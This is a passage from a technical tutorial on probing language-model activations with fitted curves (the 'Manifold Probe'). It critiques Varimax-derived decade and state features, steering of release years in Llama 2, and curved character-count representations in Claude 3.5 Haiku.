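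Cook and Forzani (2008), in *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression*, model each observation as a constant plus a few directions multiplied by functions of the label, plus normal noise that is independent of the label. This is the additive model with a normal η. They prove that the maximum-likelihood read-outs span the same space as the canonical-correlation weights. The read-outs remain consistent if the noise isn't normal, and even if the basis is wrong, as long as the chosen functions correlate sufficiently with the true ones. In a simulation where the true function was exponential, a quadratic basis did much better than a straight line, and polynomials of degree three to six did as well as the exponential itself.

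*Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation* (Breiman and Friedman, 1982; journal version 1985) introduced another related method, alternating conditional expectations (ACE), which allows nonlinear transformations on both sides of a regression. For two variables X and Y, ACE looks for functions θ(Y) and φ(X) with the highest possible correlation. It replaces φ(X) with the average of θ(Y) at each X, then θ(Y) with the average of φ(X) at each Y, rescales, and repeats. The Manifold Probe follows the same cycle, with Y as the concept value and a smoothing spline for the average at each Y, but it allows only a linear function of the activations.

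This restriction makes the method less general. The highest correlation ACE can reach is zero only if the two variables are independent, so in principle ACE detects any dependence. The Manifold Probe can miss a concept that changes the spread of the activations but not their mean. However, the restriction gives each feature a single direction, which an unrestricted function of thousands of entries would not have.

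Breiman and Friedman also tested how much the repeated smoothing overfits. They generated 100 datasets of 200 points from y = exp(sin x + ε/2), for which the best transformations are log y and sin x. ACE's estimate of the highest correlation averaged 0.808, compared with 0.814 from the known transformations and a true value of 0.8165. This suggests that smoothing z causes little overfitting, but they tested a model with only one predictor, rather than the thousands in an activation.

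The danger grows with the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, 280 basis functions and about 14,750 training titles in Modell's data, large-sample theory predicts that fitting pure noise without penalties would give a highest training R² of about 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a single function chosen in advance. Buja, in *Remarks on Functional Canonical Variates, Alternating Least Squares Methods and Ace*, warns that people who don't know the artefacts of these methods may misinterpret the results. The R package *acepack* implements ACE and can be used to experiment on small data.

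### When other meanings change with the concept

The derivation of uₖ depends on an assumption about everything else in the input. Take the additive model x = φ(z) + η, let η̄ be the mean of η, and measure φ from its own mean. With unlimited data,

uₖ = E[fₖ(x − x̄)] = E[fₖφ] + E[fₖ(η − η̄)].

The first term is the true direction. Because fₖ has mean zero, the second equals E[fₖη], which vanishes if η is independent of z. Modell's proof uses independence here, but it would be enough for the mean of η to be the same at every z, even if its spread varies.

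If the condition fails, each uₖ also includes E[fₖη], and the features change too. They describe the curve E[x | z], which is φ(z) plus the average of η at that z. More data only makes the estimate of this combined curve more precise.

We can see how large the error can be by adding a third entry to the activation in the small example. This entry represents the type of work and equals 3s plus noise of variance one, where s is +1 for a book and −1 for a song. The share of books rises steadily with z, so that the average of s at a given z is 0.5z. Once the type is known, the entry doesn't depend on the year. Yet E[f₁ · 3s] = 1.5, so the probe returns u₁ = (2, 0, 1.5) instead of the true (2, 0, 0). Its length is 2.5 instead of 2, and its direction is off by 37 degrees.

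The problem barely shows in the R², which rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. The held-out titles have the same mixture of books and songs, so the type of work helps to predict the year there too. Fitting books and songs separately, or testing on a sample with a different mixture, can detect the problem.

If the attribute s is known, one can also correct for it by including it in the regressions. Regressing the third entry on both f₁ and s gives coefficients of 0 for f₁ and 3 for s, which restores the true direction. To keep s from distorting the features as well, one has to regress it out of both the activations and the basis functions before fitting. Neither correction is possible when the attribute is unknown.

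Some attributes cannot be separated even in principle, because the concept value determines them. In arithmetic, for example, the last digit of 23 × 17 = 391 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so no choice of problems can vary the last digit while holding that partial product fixed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 arithmetic quantities like these in three language models. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities shared directions more than chance would explain. When the researchers removed the directions of related quantities, the evidence for a quantity's own shape rose in only 19% of 1,330 cases. Requiring a rise is a demanding standard, but the overlap is common enough that independence needs checking in every application.

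If the additive model fails and the curve's shape varies with context, the probe still returns the average curve E[x | z]. As with centroids, this average may not match the curve in any individual context.

### Order and rotation

The probe ranks features by how well the activations predict them, which can differ greatly from how much variance they contribute to the activations. Feature fₖ contributes a variance of ‖uₖ‖². In the original two-entry example, the contributions are 4 and 1, out of a total variance of 7. The curve's reverse R², which is the share of the variance in the activations that the concept value predicts, is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71.

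If we add an entry equal to 0.1f₃(z) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, where f₃ is a smooth function uncorrelated with the other two, its R² is 0.01/0.0101, or 0.99. With weak penalties it therefore becomes the top feature, although it accounts for only 0.2% of the curve's variance. Conversely, a direction of length 1 in noise of variance 19 has an R² of only 0.05, but it bends the curve as much as f₂ does.

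The ridge penalty changes this order because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a small signal. If λ_w = 0.02n for every feature, the value that determines the ranking, 1 − ν/n, falls to 0.33 for f₃, below 0.80 for f₁ and 0.50 for f₂, so f₃, the smallest direction, drops from first place to last.

Trained networks differ in the same way. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained small networks to recover two hidden quantities. Linear read-outs predicted the quantities with an R² of 1.000 whether or not training included a penalty on the size of the weights. But linear functions of the two quantities explained 99% of the variance in the network's activations with the penalty and only 78% without it. A report of a fit should therefore give both the R² and the length of uₖ for each feature.

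The individual features are also less meaningful than the curve they form. In the two-entry example, replace f₁ and f₂ with

f_a = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and f_b = (f₁ − f₂)/√2,

and the directions with u_a = (2, 1)/√2 and u_b = (2, −1)/√2. The new features also have variance one and are uncorrelated, and u_a f_a + u_b f_b gives exactly the same curve. Each now has an R² of 0.65. Any rotation of the features works in this way as long as the directions rotate with them. Ranking by predictability selects one version, but if two R² values are close, a slightly different sample can select another.

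One may therefore choose a rotation that is easier to interpret. Modell uses Varimax, a factor-analysis method that looks for features close to zero over most of their range. If a rotated feature responds mainly to one decade, a linear read-out can pick out that decade. This does not show that the network stores decades as separate units, because Varimax is designed to favour such features.

### How many features to keep

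Modell adds features until their test R² stays below zero. A useless feature typically scores slightly below zero, because its predictions vary and are unrelated to the target. A single negative value is a weak reason to stop, because the features are ordered using the training data and a later one may do better on held-out examples.

Cook and Forzani consider criteria for choosing the number of dimensions without held-out data. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether all the remaining canonical correlations could be zero, while AIC and BIC balance the quality of the fit against a penalty for each extra parameter. In simulations with 200 observations and up to 80 predictors, the test and AIC tended to choose slightly too many dimensions as the number of predictors grew, and BIC too few. They preferred AIC overall because choosing too many dimensions, unlike choosing too few, loses no information.

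These criteria rely on having far more examples than predictors. At the size of the release-year data, the usual approximation for the likelihood-ratio test fails. With no penalties and activations of pure noise, the test statistic would exceed the value expected under that approximation by well over a hundred standard deviations. Held-out R² is a better guide for data of this size.

Like the choice of layer, this choice needs a validation set separate from the test set, and skipping that step can cause a large bias. In a study of 153 people, Tuzhilina and colleagues related brain activity in 229 regions to nine questionnaire scores. Cross-validation selected a penalty that gave a correlation of 0.148 on the held-out parts. When they repeated the whole selection inside each training set and scored it on people left out of that set, the average correlation was 0.044.

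The length of uₖ provides a further check. For a fixed function unrelated to the activations, the estimated direction is typically 1/√n times as long as the activations' typical distance from their mean, or about 0.8% of that distance with 14,750 examples. A feature whose direction is no longer than this may be real if its test R² is high, but its contribution to the drawn curve is mostly noise.

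The right number of features also depends on the purpose. Finding which functions of the year a later layer could read means counting every feature with a reliably positive test R². A plot of the curve's shape can leave out features with very short directions, which hardly affect it. Keeping only three features to make plotting easy gives a projection, which can look flatter than the full curve or cross itself where the full curve doesn't.

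Breiman and Friedman suggest rerunning the fit on random subsets or bootstrap samples when predictors are strongly correlated, as the entries of an activation are. For release years, the resampling should draw creators with all their titles rather than individual titles. The runs should be compared on the complete curve φ̂, because the separate features may rotate between runs even when the curve hardly moves.

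## Worked case: release years and American places in Llama 2

Modell tried the Manifold Probe on the smallest Llama 2 model, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of dated works and American places.

### Data and settings

Modell used the bare names, saved the activation at the last token after every layer, and held out half of the names for testing.

| | Release years | American places |
|---|---|---|
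| Names in the original list | 31,321 | 29,997 |
| Names after filtering | 29,503 | 17,381 |
| Names in the training half | about 14,750 | about 8,690 |
| Range | 1950 to 2020 | 24.5° to 49.5° N, 66.5° to 125° W |
| Knots | 280 | 40 by 80 |
| Distance between knots | about 3 months | about 60 to 70 km |

The penalties are essential for places. The 40 by 80 grid gives roughly 3,200 basis functions, and the activations have 4,096 entries, but there are only 8,690 training places. By the same large-sample theory that gave 0.41 for release years, an unpenalised fit to pure noise would reach a training R² of about 0.97. Even if half of the functions covered only ocean or foreign territory and dropped out of the fit, the training R² would be 0.87. All the scores below come from the test half.

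Modell describes the split only as 50-50, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of theirs. If Modell's split ignored creators, the test scores for release years are too high. They are probably most inflated for functions that respond to a short period, because many careers fit within such a period.

He also removed about 12,600 places without saying which. The original list included ZIP codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the West Coast, and colleges, many of which have a state in their name. If such names remained, a read-out could get part of a place's location from its name.

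### Functions of the year

As in the previous section, a feature is a function of the concept value. At layer 16, halfway through the model, the activations best predict a feature that is almost linear in the release year. The same is true at every other layer, and the feature's test R² stays very close to that of a ridge probe for the year. Someone who only wants to predict release dates therefore gains almost nothing from the more flexible method. The method does add further features, which must be nonlinear in the year because they are uncorrelated with the first.

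These further features are much harder to predict. Modell rotated the top five into a different set of five, as explained below, with test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34, an average of about 0.39. The original five must have about the same average, because a rotation doesn't change the total squared error of the predictions and each feature has a variance close to one. If the first of the original five scores about 0.79, as Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe did, the other four average about 0.29. That is far above chance for a test set of this size, but the typical error is still 84% of the error from always guessing the mean.

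The bends become readable over the same layers as the year, with scores that rise through the first half of the model and then level off. If the model first built a straight line and bent it later, the bends would become readable in later layers than the year.

### Functions of the place

For places, three features are considerably more predictable than the rest at every layer. A flat surface would need only two, since every linear function of position is a weighted sum of latitude, longitude and a constant. The three features are uncorrelated, so they can't all be linear functions of position, and the surface must be curved.

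The best of the three features has a higher test R² than latitude or longitude. This result is the main support for Modell's statement that the model represents some features more precisely than the concept values themselves, because the best feature for release years only matches the test R² of the year itself.

The comparison slightly favors the new method, however, because latitude and longitude are only two of the many linear functions of position on a map. Suppose that they are uncorrelated over the sample, each with a variance of one and an R² of 0.80, and that the prediction of latitude has a covariance of 0.05 with longitude. The diagonal function (latitude + longitude)/√2 then has an R² of 0.85, though it is also linear. A fairer baseline is the weighted sum of latitude and longitude that the activations predict best. A feature must beat this baseline to show that the activations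 predict a nonlinear function better than every linear one.

### Varimax rotation

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, chooses the rotation that makes the features as sparse as possible. For features g₁ to g_d that are uncorrelated and have variance one, it maximises

Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ gₖ(zᵢ)⁴.

The original formula also subtracts the square of each feature's mean square, but that is constant here. With the mean square fixed, a feature's mean fourth power can increase only if its large values are concentrated in fewer examples. A feature that is always 1 or −1 has a mean fourth power of 1. A feature that is zero for 90% of the examples and √10 or −√10 for the rest has the same mean square, but a mean fourth power of 10.

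Modell applied Varimax to the top five year features and the top 32 place features from layer 16. Many of the rotated place features are large in one state and small elsewhere. He concludes from the rotated year features that linear functions of the activations can approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

That separation holds more for averages than for single titles. R² is between 0.34 and 0.44, so the typical error in predicting a rotated feature from one activation is still 75% to 81% of the error from guessing the mean.

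### Whether the categories come from the model

The evidence that the model stores decades and states as separate categories is weak for decades. A curve that bends like a parabola has linear read-outs that peak at any chosen year. A threshold on the read-out that peaks in 1985 separates the 1980s from all other years, and a threshold on the one that peaks in 1978 separates 1973 to 1983 just as easily. The bend therefore makes decades linearly separable, as it would any other ten-year period.

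The peaks in the rotated features are no better as evidence, because Varimax produces peaks from perfectly smooth functions. Let z run evenly from 0 to 1, and take the waves f₁ = √2 cos πz and f₂ = √2 cos 2πz. After a rotation by an angle θ, the two mean fourth powers add up to

3 + 1.5 sin² 2θ.

The value is lowest for the original waves, at θ = 0°, and highest at θ = 45°, where the features are cos πz + cos 2πz and its mirror image. The first feature peaks at the start of the range and the second at the end, although nothing in the waves marks the two ends as categories.

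With more waves, the peaks become narrower. A constant and the first six cosine waves, stretched to cover 1950 to 2020, can be rotated into seven new functions, each equal to √7 (about 2.65) in the middle of one decade and exactly zero in the middle of the other six. The peaks are ten years apart only because 70 years are divided among seven functions. Modell rotated only five features, too few to have one for each decade.

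The same arithmetic applies to places. The 48 contiguous states cover about 8 million square kilometres, so 32 patches of equal size would each cover about 250,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Wyoming. Thirty-two smooth functions would probably produce patches about as large as a state whether or not the model represents states. Patches that followed state borders would be much less likely to arise by chance.

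The same effect appears in other fields. In climate research, *Lagged teleconnections of climate variables identified via complex rotated Maximum Covariance Analysis* (2021) describes how Varimax turns patterns spread over a whole map into compact ones. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) simulated the visual system of a moving animal. Its upper layers learnt a spread-out representation of position, which sparse coding turned into units that each responded in one area. Like Varimax, sparse coding favours values near zero.

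Smooth features without categories are also what one would expect a language model to learn. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. They assumed that how often two years appear together depends only on the time between them. For years, they found that this frequency falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. They then proved that each principal component of the embeddings is a wave in time, with an amplitude proportional to

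√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)),

where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly the frequency of joint mentions falls off. Slow waves are therefore the largest. For the 48 states, a model based only on the distances between their centres gave slowly varying patterns, which agreed well with those in word embeddings and in a language model. The theory covers words that name a year or a state, and not song titles, but it shows that a bent curve or sheet can arise without decades or regions.

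*Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) notes that statisticians have long disputed what a Varimax rotation means. Rohe and Zeng prove in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) that it can recover real factors if the factors are independent of one another and their distributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A factor that is zero for more than five sixths of the examples always meets the second condition.

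Functions of a single year badly violate the first condition, because the almost linear feature determines all the others. State features violate it too, since a place in Iowa can't also be in Ohio, but less badly, because ruling out one of 48 states gives little information about the others. The theorem therefore doesn't help with decade features and gives at most loose support for state features.

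For places, Gurnee and Tegmark also raise the opposite worry, that a model might store only which state a place is in. A latitude probe could then add up the state directions, each weighted by that state's latitude, and the map would come from the probe. When they left a state out of the probe's training data, the probe put its places in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model stores more than state membership. They conjectured that it uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. Features centred on states would also fit such a mesh.

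A few further checks could help to decide:

- Rotate four, six and eight features instead of five, or shorten the range to 1957 to 2013. If the model stores decades, the peaks should stay in the same years. If they spread out to fill whatever range is available, the rotation is producing them.
- Look at the raw read-outs for places on both sides of a state border. A category should give a jump at the border and little change within the state. The fitted feature itself is unsuitable for this test, because the roughness penalty blurs any jump.
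- Plot pairs of read-outs before the rotation. In 300,000 articles from the *New York Times*, Rohe and Zeng found that such plots showed separate streaks running out from the centre, which Varimax then lined up with the axes. A smooth function of one quantity gives a single curve instead.

Until someone has done this, decades are best treated as a convenient way to describe the curve. State features are more plausible, since a model has to learn many facts of the form "this town is in Iowa", but the rotation alone doesn't show that they exist.

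### Steering the release year

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell fitted one with three features at every layer and used its points as steering vectors. He drew 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade, and put each into a prompt about its release date. At the last token of the title, he changed the activation x to

x + αφ̂(z), with α = 100,

where z is the target year and φ̂(z) is the corresponding point on the fitted curve, measured from the mean activation. He repeated this for 70 target years between 1950 and 2020 at each of the 32 layers, which makes 2,240 altered runs per work and about 3.1 million in all. Each time, he recorded the probability that the model would complete the prompt with each year from 1945 to 2025.

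An intervention's score is the model's probability of producing a year within two years of the target. An unaltered run can't average more than 5/70, or about 7%, over the 70 targets, because any year lies within two years of at most five of them.

The interventions did better than this in the early and middle layers, peaking at layers 8 and 14, but their success fell sharply after layer 15. The degree of success and the best layer also varied a good deal with the target year. Modell's plot of the probability of each completion against the target shows dark diagonal streaks, so the answers tended to follow the target. But the colour scale stops at a probability of 0.1, so even the darkest parts may stand for years that the model would give only one time in ten. Modell describes the result as "some success".

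The model still completed the prompt with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. This check is needed because a vector that broke the model would also change its answers. The 1950s may be an exception because they are at the end of the range, where a spline fit is least certain and the curve tends to be farthest from the mean.

### The multiplier of 100

The size of the intervention is hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. The fitted φ̂(z) is in the activations' own units and already estimates how far the year z moves an activation from the mean. Under the additive model, changing a work's year from z₀ to z requires

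x + φ̂(z) − φ̂(z₀),

with a multiplier of 1. Modell instead leaves the original year in place and adds the new one a hundred times over. Suppose that the works are spread evenly around 1985. For a target of 2000, the activation then moves as far along the first direction as a change of 1,500 years would take it. A rescaling of φ̂ in the code would change this, but the paper mentions none.

Unless the year accounts for a tiny share of the activations' variance, the added vector also moves them far outside the range that the model normally produces. If that share is r (the reverse R²), the typical length of φ̂ is √r times the activations' typical distance from their mean, so the added vector is 100√r times that distance. This is ten times the distance for r = 1%, and still equal to it for r = 0.01%.

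Such large vectors can still steer because Llama 2 rescales each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Once the added vector is much longer than the rest of the activation, the result depends mostly on the added vector's direction. On a curve in three dimensions, each year lies in a different direction from the mean, so the rescaled activation can still represent the target year. The experiment may therefore show that the direction of φ̂(z) represents the year, without showing whether its length represents anything.

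Smaller edits can work in a related case. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) changed the birth years that Llama 2 13B gives for famous people. They used partial least squares, a regression that finds directions along which the activations vary together with the model's answers, and kept the edits within the range of natural activations. For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, moving along one such direction shifted the answer from 1880 to 2012, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the size of the edit and the year. They applied each edit over a window rather than at a single point because later computation might otherwise undo it. They tested only whether the answers came in the right order, which is easier than reaching a chosen year.

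### Comparisons the experiment lacks

Modell's experiment uses only unaltered runs as a baseline. That is enough for the diagonal streaks to be good evidence that the fitted directions affect the year the model gives, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to make the answers follow 70 different targets in order.

They can't show that the bend of the curve matters. Testing that would also require steering along a straight line, using only the direction of the first feature. From the mean, a straight line points in only two directions, towards earlier and towards later years. With a multiplier of α = 100, the rescaling would remove most of the difference between a target of 2000 and one of 2015, so the straight line would fail for a reason unrelated to how the model represents time. A fair comparison would choose the best multiplier for each method on a separate set of works.

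The natural-sized replacement above tests the fitted curve more directly. If it fails but the hundredfold version succeeds, later layers may be getting the year mainly from elsewhere, such as the creator's name earlier in the prompt, or from directions that the three features don't capture.

A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbance alone. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a single neuron in layer 19 of the same model and used nine random neurons from that layer as a similar control. The single neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release date, and fixing it at different values changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They fixed the neuron at every token, including the one where the answer begins, which may explain why the intervention worked at a depth where Modell's edit to the title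 alone had almost no effect.

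## How a fitted curve compares with a linear probe

A linear probe predicts the concept value and a fitted curve predicts the activation, so a single score isn't enough to compare them. A fair comparison measures the error in the decoded value, the share of activation variance explained, and how each method performs outside the training range. It uses the same held-out examples for both methods and tunes the penalties for each separately.

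The R² of the Manifold Probe's best function is not comparable with a linear probe's R² for the year, because the Manifold Probe selects that function for how well the activations predict it. A fair comparison of decoding requires both methods to predict the year.

### Two scores for the same activations

In the two-entry example from earlier, the activation is (2z, f₂(z)) plus noise of variance one in each entry, where f₂ is a parabola. The entries have variances 5 and 2, and the curve explains 5/7 of the total variance, or 71%. A straight line can follow only the 2z part, which has variance 4, so it explains 4/7, or 57%. The linear probe for z has an R² of 0.8, which doesn't show that the line misses f₂.

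These shares depend on how much variance is unrelated to the curve. A third entry containing only noise of variance 93 would reduce them to 4% and 5% without changing the curve, but their ratio would still be 4/5. This ratio is the fraction of the curve's variance that a straight, evenly spaced line captures, and it is easier to compare across layers and models than either share.

Overfitting is a smaller problem for a fitted curve than for a linear probe because the curve's regression has fewer predictors. With 14,750 titles, ten fixed functions unrelated to the activations would explain on average about 0.07% of the training variance, whereas a probe with 4,096 weights would explain 28% of the variance in a random target.

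### Decoding a value from the curve

The simplest decoder returns the z whose point on the curve lies nearest to the activation. This works well if the noise is equally large in all directions. In a real network, context moves the activation much further in some directions than in others, and a large distance in one of those directions means little. If the noise is normal with the same covariance matrix C at every z, the likeliest value is the one that minimises

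(x − x̄ − φ̂(z))ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x̄ − φ̂(z)),

where x̄ is the mean activation and φ̂(z) is the fitted curve measured from it. One estimates C from the scatter of the training activations around the curve, after PCA or with some shrinkage if there are thousands of entries.

Multiplying this out and dropping the term without z shows that the decoder picks the z with the highest score

φ̂(z)ᵀC⁻¹(x − x̄) − ½ φ̂(z)ᵀC⁻¹φ̂(z).

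For any fixed z, the score is a linear function of the activation with weights C⁻¹φ̂(z). Decoding from a curve therefore amounts to running one linear probe for every possible value, with weights that change smoothly from one value to the next. If all values are equally common, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Otherwise, one first adds the logarithm of each value's frequency to its score.

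Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier on lists of numbers. Its weight vectors form such a family, which they call a linear field probe.

Suppose the activation in the two-entry example is (2, 1.5). The linear probe uses only the first entry and returns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The second entry is this high only near the ends of the range, so the nearest point on the curve is at z = 1.38. The probability distribution over z has a mean of 1.26. The mean is the right estimate for a comparison by R² because it minimises the squared error.

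The gain in accuracy depends on ‖φ′(z)‖, the speed at which the curve moves through activation space as z changes. If the noise is small and has standard deviation σ in every direction, the error of the nearest point has a standard deviation of about σ/‖φ′(z)‖. In the example, ‖φ′(z)‖² = 4 + 5z². With σ = 0.1, the linear probe's typical error is 0.05 everywhere. The curve's typical error is also 0.05 in the middle of the range, but it falls to 0.023 at the ends, where the parabola is steep. Over the whole range, the curve reduces the mean squared error by 43%, but R² rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9986. When R² is close to 1, it is better to compare errors in the concept's own units, such as years or characters.

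### Outside the training range

A linear probe may extrapolate poorly because the activations don't have to continue in the same direction outside the training range. On the half circle from earlier, where z runs from 0 to 1, a linear probe trained only on values up to 0.5 has an R² of 0.999 on that quarter circle. Beyond it, the predictions rise to 0.59 at z = 0.75, then fall to 0.49 at z = 1.

A curve that continues along its tangent beyond z = 0.5 does better, but when the true value is z = 1, its nearest point still gives an estimate of 0.82. Only a basis that already contains the right shape, here a sine and a cosine, would extrapolate correctly, and the training half of the data cannot confirm that choice.

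Published tests mostly measure interpolation, which is easier than extrapolation. Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole blocks of values and averaged the results over all the blocks, most of which had neighbours on both sides. In the smallest Llama 2 model, leaving out a century of historical figures raised the proximity error only slightly, from 0.129 to 0.133. The error rose much more for places. Leaving out a country raised it from 0.071 to 0.170, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.331 to 0.473, which is close to guessing. The first and last blocks in time need separate scores because only they test extrapolation.

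### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed example of a linear probe scoring well without revealing that the representation is curved comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict newlines in text with a fixed line width, a language model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

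A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the activations vary with the count along more than one direction. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages, they needed six components to reach 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

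They also trained a classifier with 150 outputs, one for each count. Its typical error was 5 characters, which is no better than the straight line's. An R² of 0.985 corresponds to an error of about 5 characters if all counts are equally common, or about 4 if each line width contributes the same amount of text. The comparison is rough because the classifier's training doesn't minimise squared error. Still, the extra dimensions seem to help very little if only the count is needed.

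Linear probes are useful for what we can learn from the classifier's weights. Six components capture 82% of the variance in its 150 weight vectors. Each output responds most strongly near its own count, over a range that is wider for larger counts. Farther from that count, the response dips and then partly recovers, producing faint extra bands on either side of the peak.

A sparse dictionary of ten million features, similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, also captured the curve. Ten of its features track the character count. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two are usually active at once. Together the ten reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

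Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra bands, or ripples, as the result of fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. Ideally, the vector for each count would resemble the vectors for neighbouring counts and be perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. The ripples appear when the vectors are squeezed into fewer dimensions while their similarities are kept as close as possible to the ideal.

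The effect is easy to calculate for values on a circle. The best approximation keeps only the slowest waves. Five dimensions hold a constant and two waves, each with a sine and a cosine. If all of them have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two points an angle θ apart is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

This is 1 at θ = 0, falls to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. The pattern in Claude has the same form. For the real curve, Fourier waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for the response widening at higher counts.

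The ripples here are part of the representation, even though they look like the wiggles of an under-smoothed fit. A roughness penalty strong enough to remove them would lower the embedding dimension of the fitted curve.

A curve can keep 150 counts well separated using vectors of similar length. Spacing the counts a fixed distance apart along a straight line would require very long vectors for the high counts. Rescaling each activation to a standard length, as transformers do, would then push many of those vectors close together.

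The bend also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between tokens, computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by taking a dot product of two linearly transformed activations. If count a and line width b lie on matching circles, rotating one circle by a small angle ε makes the dot product cos(a − b + ε), which peaks when the count is just below the width. If both lie on a straight line, the dot product is proportional to ab and has no such peak.

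Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that rotate the two curves relative to each other, each head with a different offset. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed output of several heads differs between the two.

Attention heads also build the curve. Five heads in the first layer each produce an output close to a straight ray, and these outputs add up to a curved path. Decoding the count from these five heads gives an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises it to 0.97.

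To check that the model uses this subspace, the researchers removed the leading components of the 150 averages from the activations at one early layer. The predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. The researchers then took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

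The heads can also attend to the wrong place. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may restart. Inserting it into the prompt drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

None of these experiments moved the activation along the linear probe's single direction, so they don't measure how much control over line breaks depends on the bend. The evidence for the bend comes from the rotating heads, which need more than one dimension. Gurnee and colleagues say they started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They found the curve through the dictionary features.

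In the last step of the computation, near the end of the model, the representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token are much straighter, with only moderate curvature, and lie in perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between tokens that fit on the line and tokens that do not identified real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and is 0.5 for guessing.) A curve can therefore be necessary for describing a quantity at one stage of a model but add little at another.

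### More flexible read-outs of space and time

In 2023, before most of the work on curves, Gurnee and Tegmark tested for nonlinearity with the small neural network described earlier. They ran it on all six of their datasets, at 60% of the depth of three Llama 2 models. The table gives the change in held-out R² when the network replaces the linear probe.

| Dataset | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
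|---|---|---|---|
| World places | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| American places | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| New York places | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
| Songs, films and books | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| News headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

The network did better in nine of the eighteen comparisons, never by more than 0.020. When it did worse, the gap was sometimes much larger. For the smallest model, the network's first layer alone has more than a million weights, trained on at most about 40,000 examples, so overfitting can easily hurt the network more than its flexibility helps.

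World places are the exception, because there the nonlinear network did better than the linear probe in all three models and explained 13% to 19% of the variance that the probe did not. This would make sense if the models represent the globe on a curved surface, since latitude and longitude are not linear functions of position on a sphere. The comparison can't confirm this, because a nonlinear read-out doesn't show the shape of the representation.

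### High scores from random features

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a network with random weights turns an input value z into many random waves, cos(w₁z + b₁), cos(w₂z + b₂) and so on. With enough waves, a weighted sum of them can closely approximate any smooth function of z, including z itself, so a linear probe predicts z almost perfectly.

Kutluozen and colleagues passed two hidden quantities through 256 random waves and then through an untrained two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the linear probe's R² was close to 1. The points lay on a saddle-shaped surface that bent mostly in directions the probe did not use.

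The reverse R² measures how well the concept values predict the activations. Computed here with a linear function, it was only about 0.2 in the wide random networks. It was much higher in trained networks, as described earlier, particularly with a penalty on large weights.

A low reverse R² has an innocent explanation when the activations vary in many other ways. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide it by a ceiling. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the activations' principal components, from largest to smallest, and r the number of concept values that aren't linear functions of one another. No linear function of the concept values can explain more than

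(λ₁ + … + λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

the share held by the first r components. In the two-entry example, r is 1 and the ceiling is 5/7. The reverse R² of 4/7 is then 80% of what a single quantity could reach. (The curve also explains 5/7, but this is a coincidence. With two functions of z its own ceiling would be 1.)

A linear probe on DINOv3, a trained image model, predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an average R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better choice of ridge penalty. The reverse R² separated the two models far more sharply, at 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

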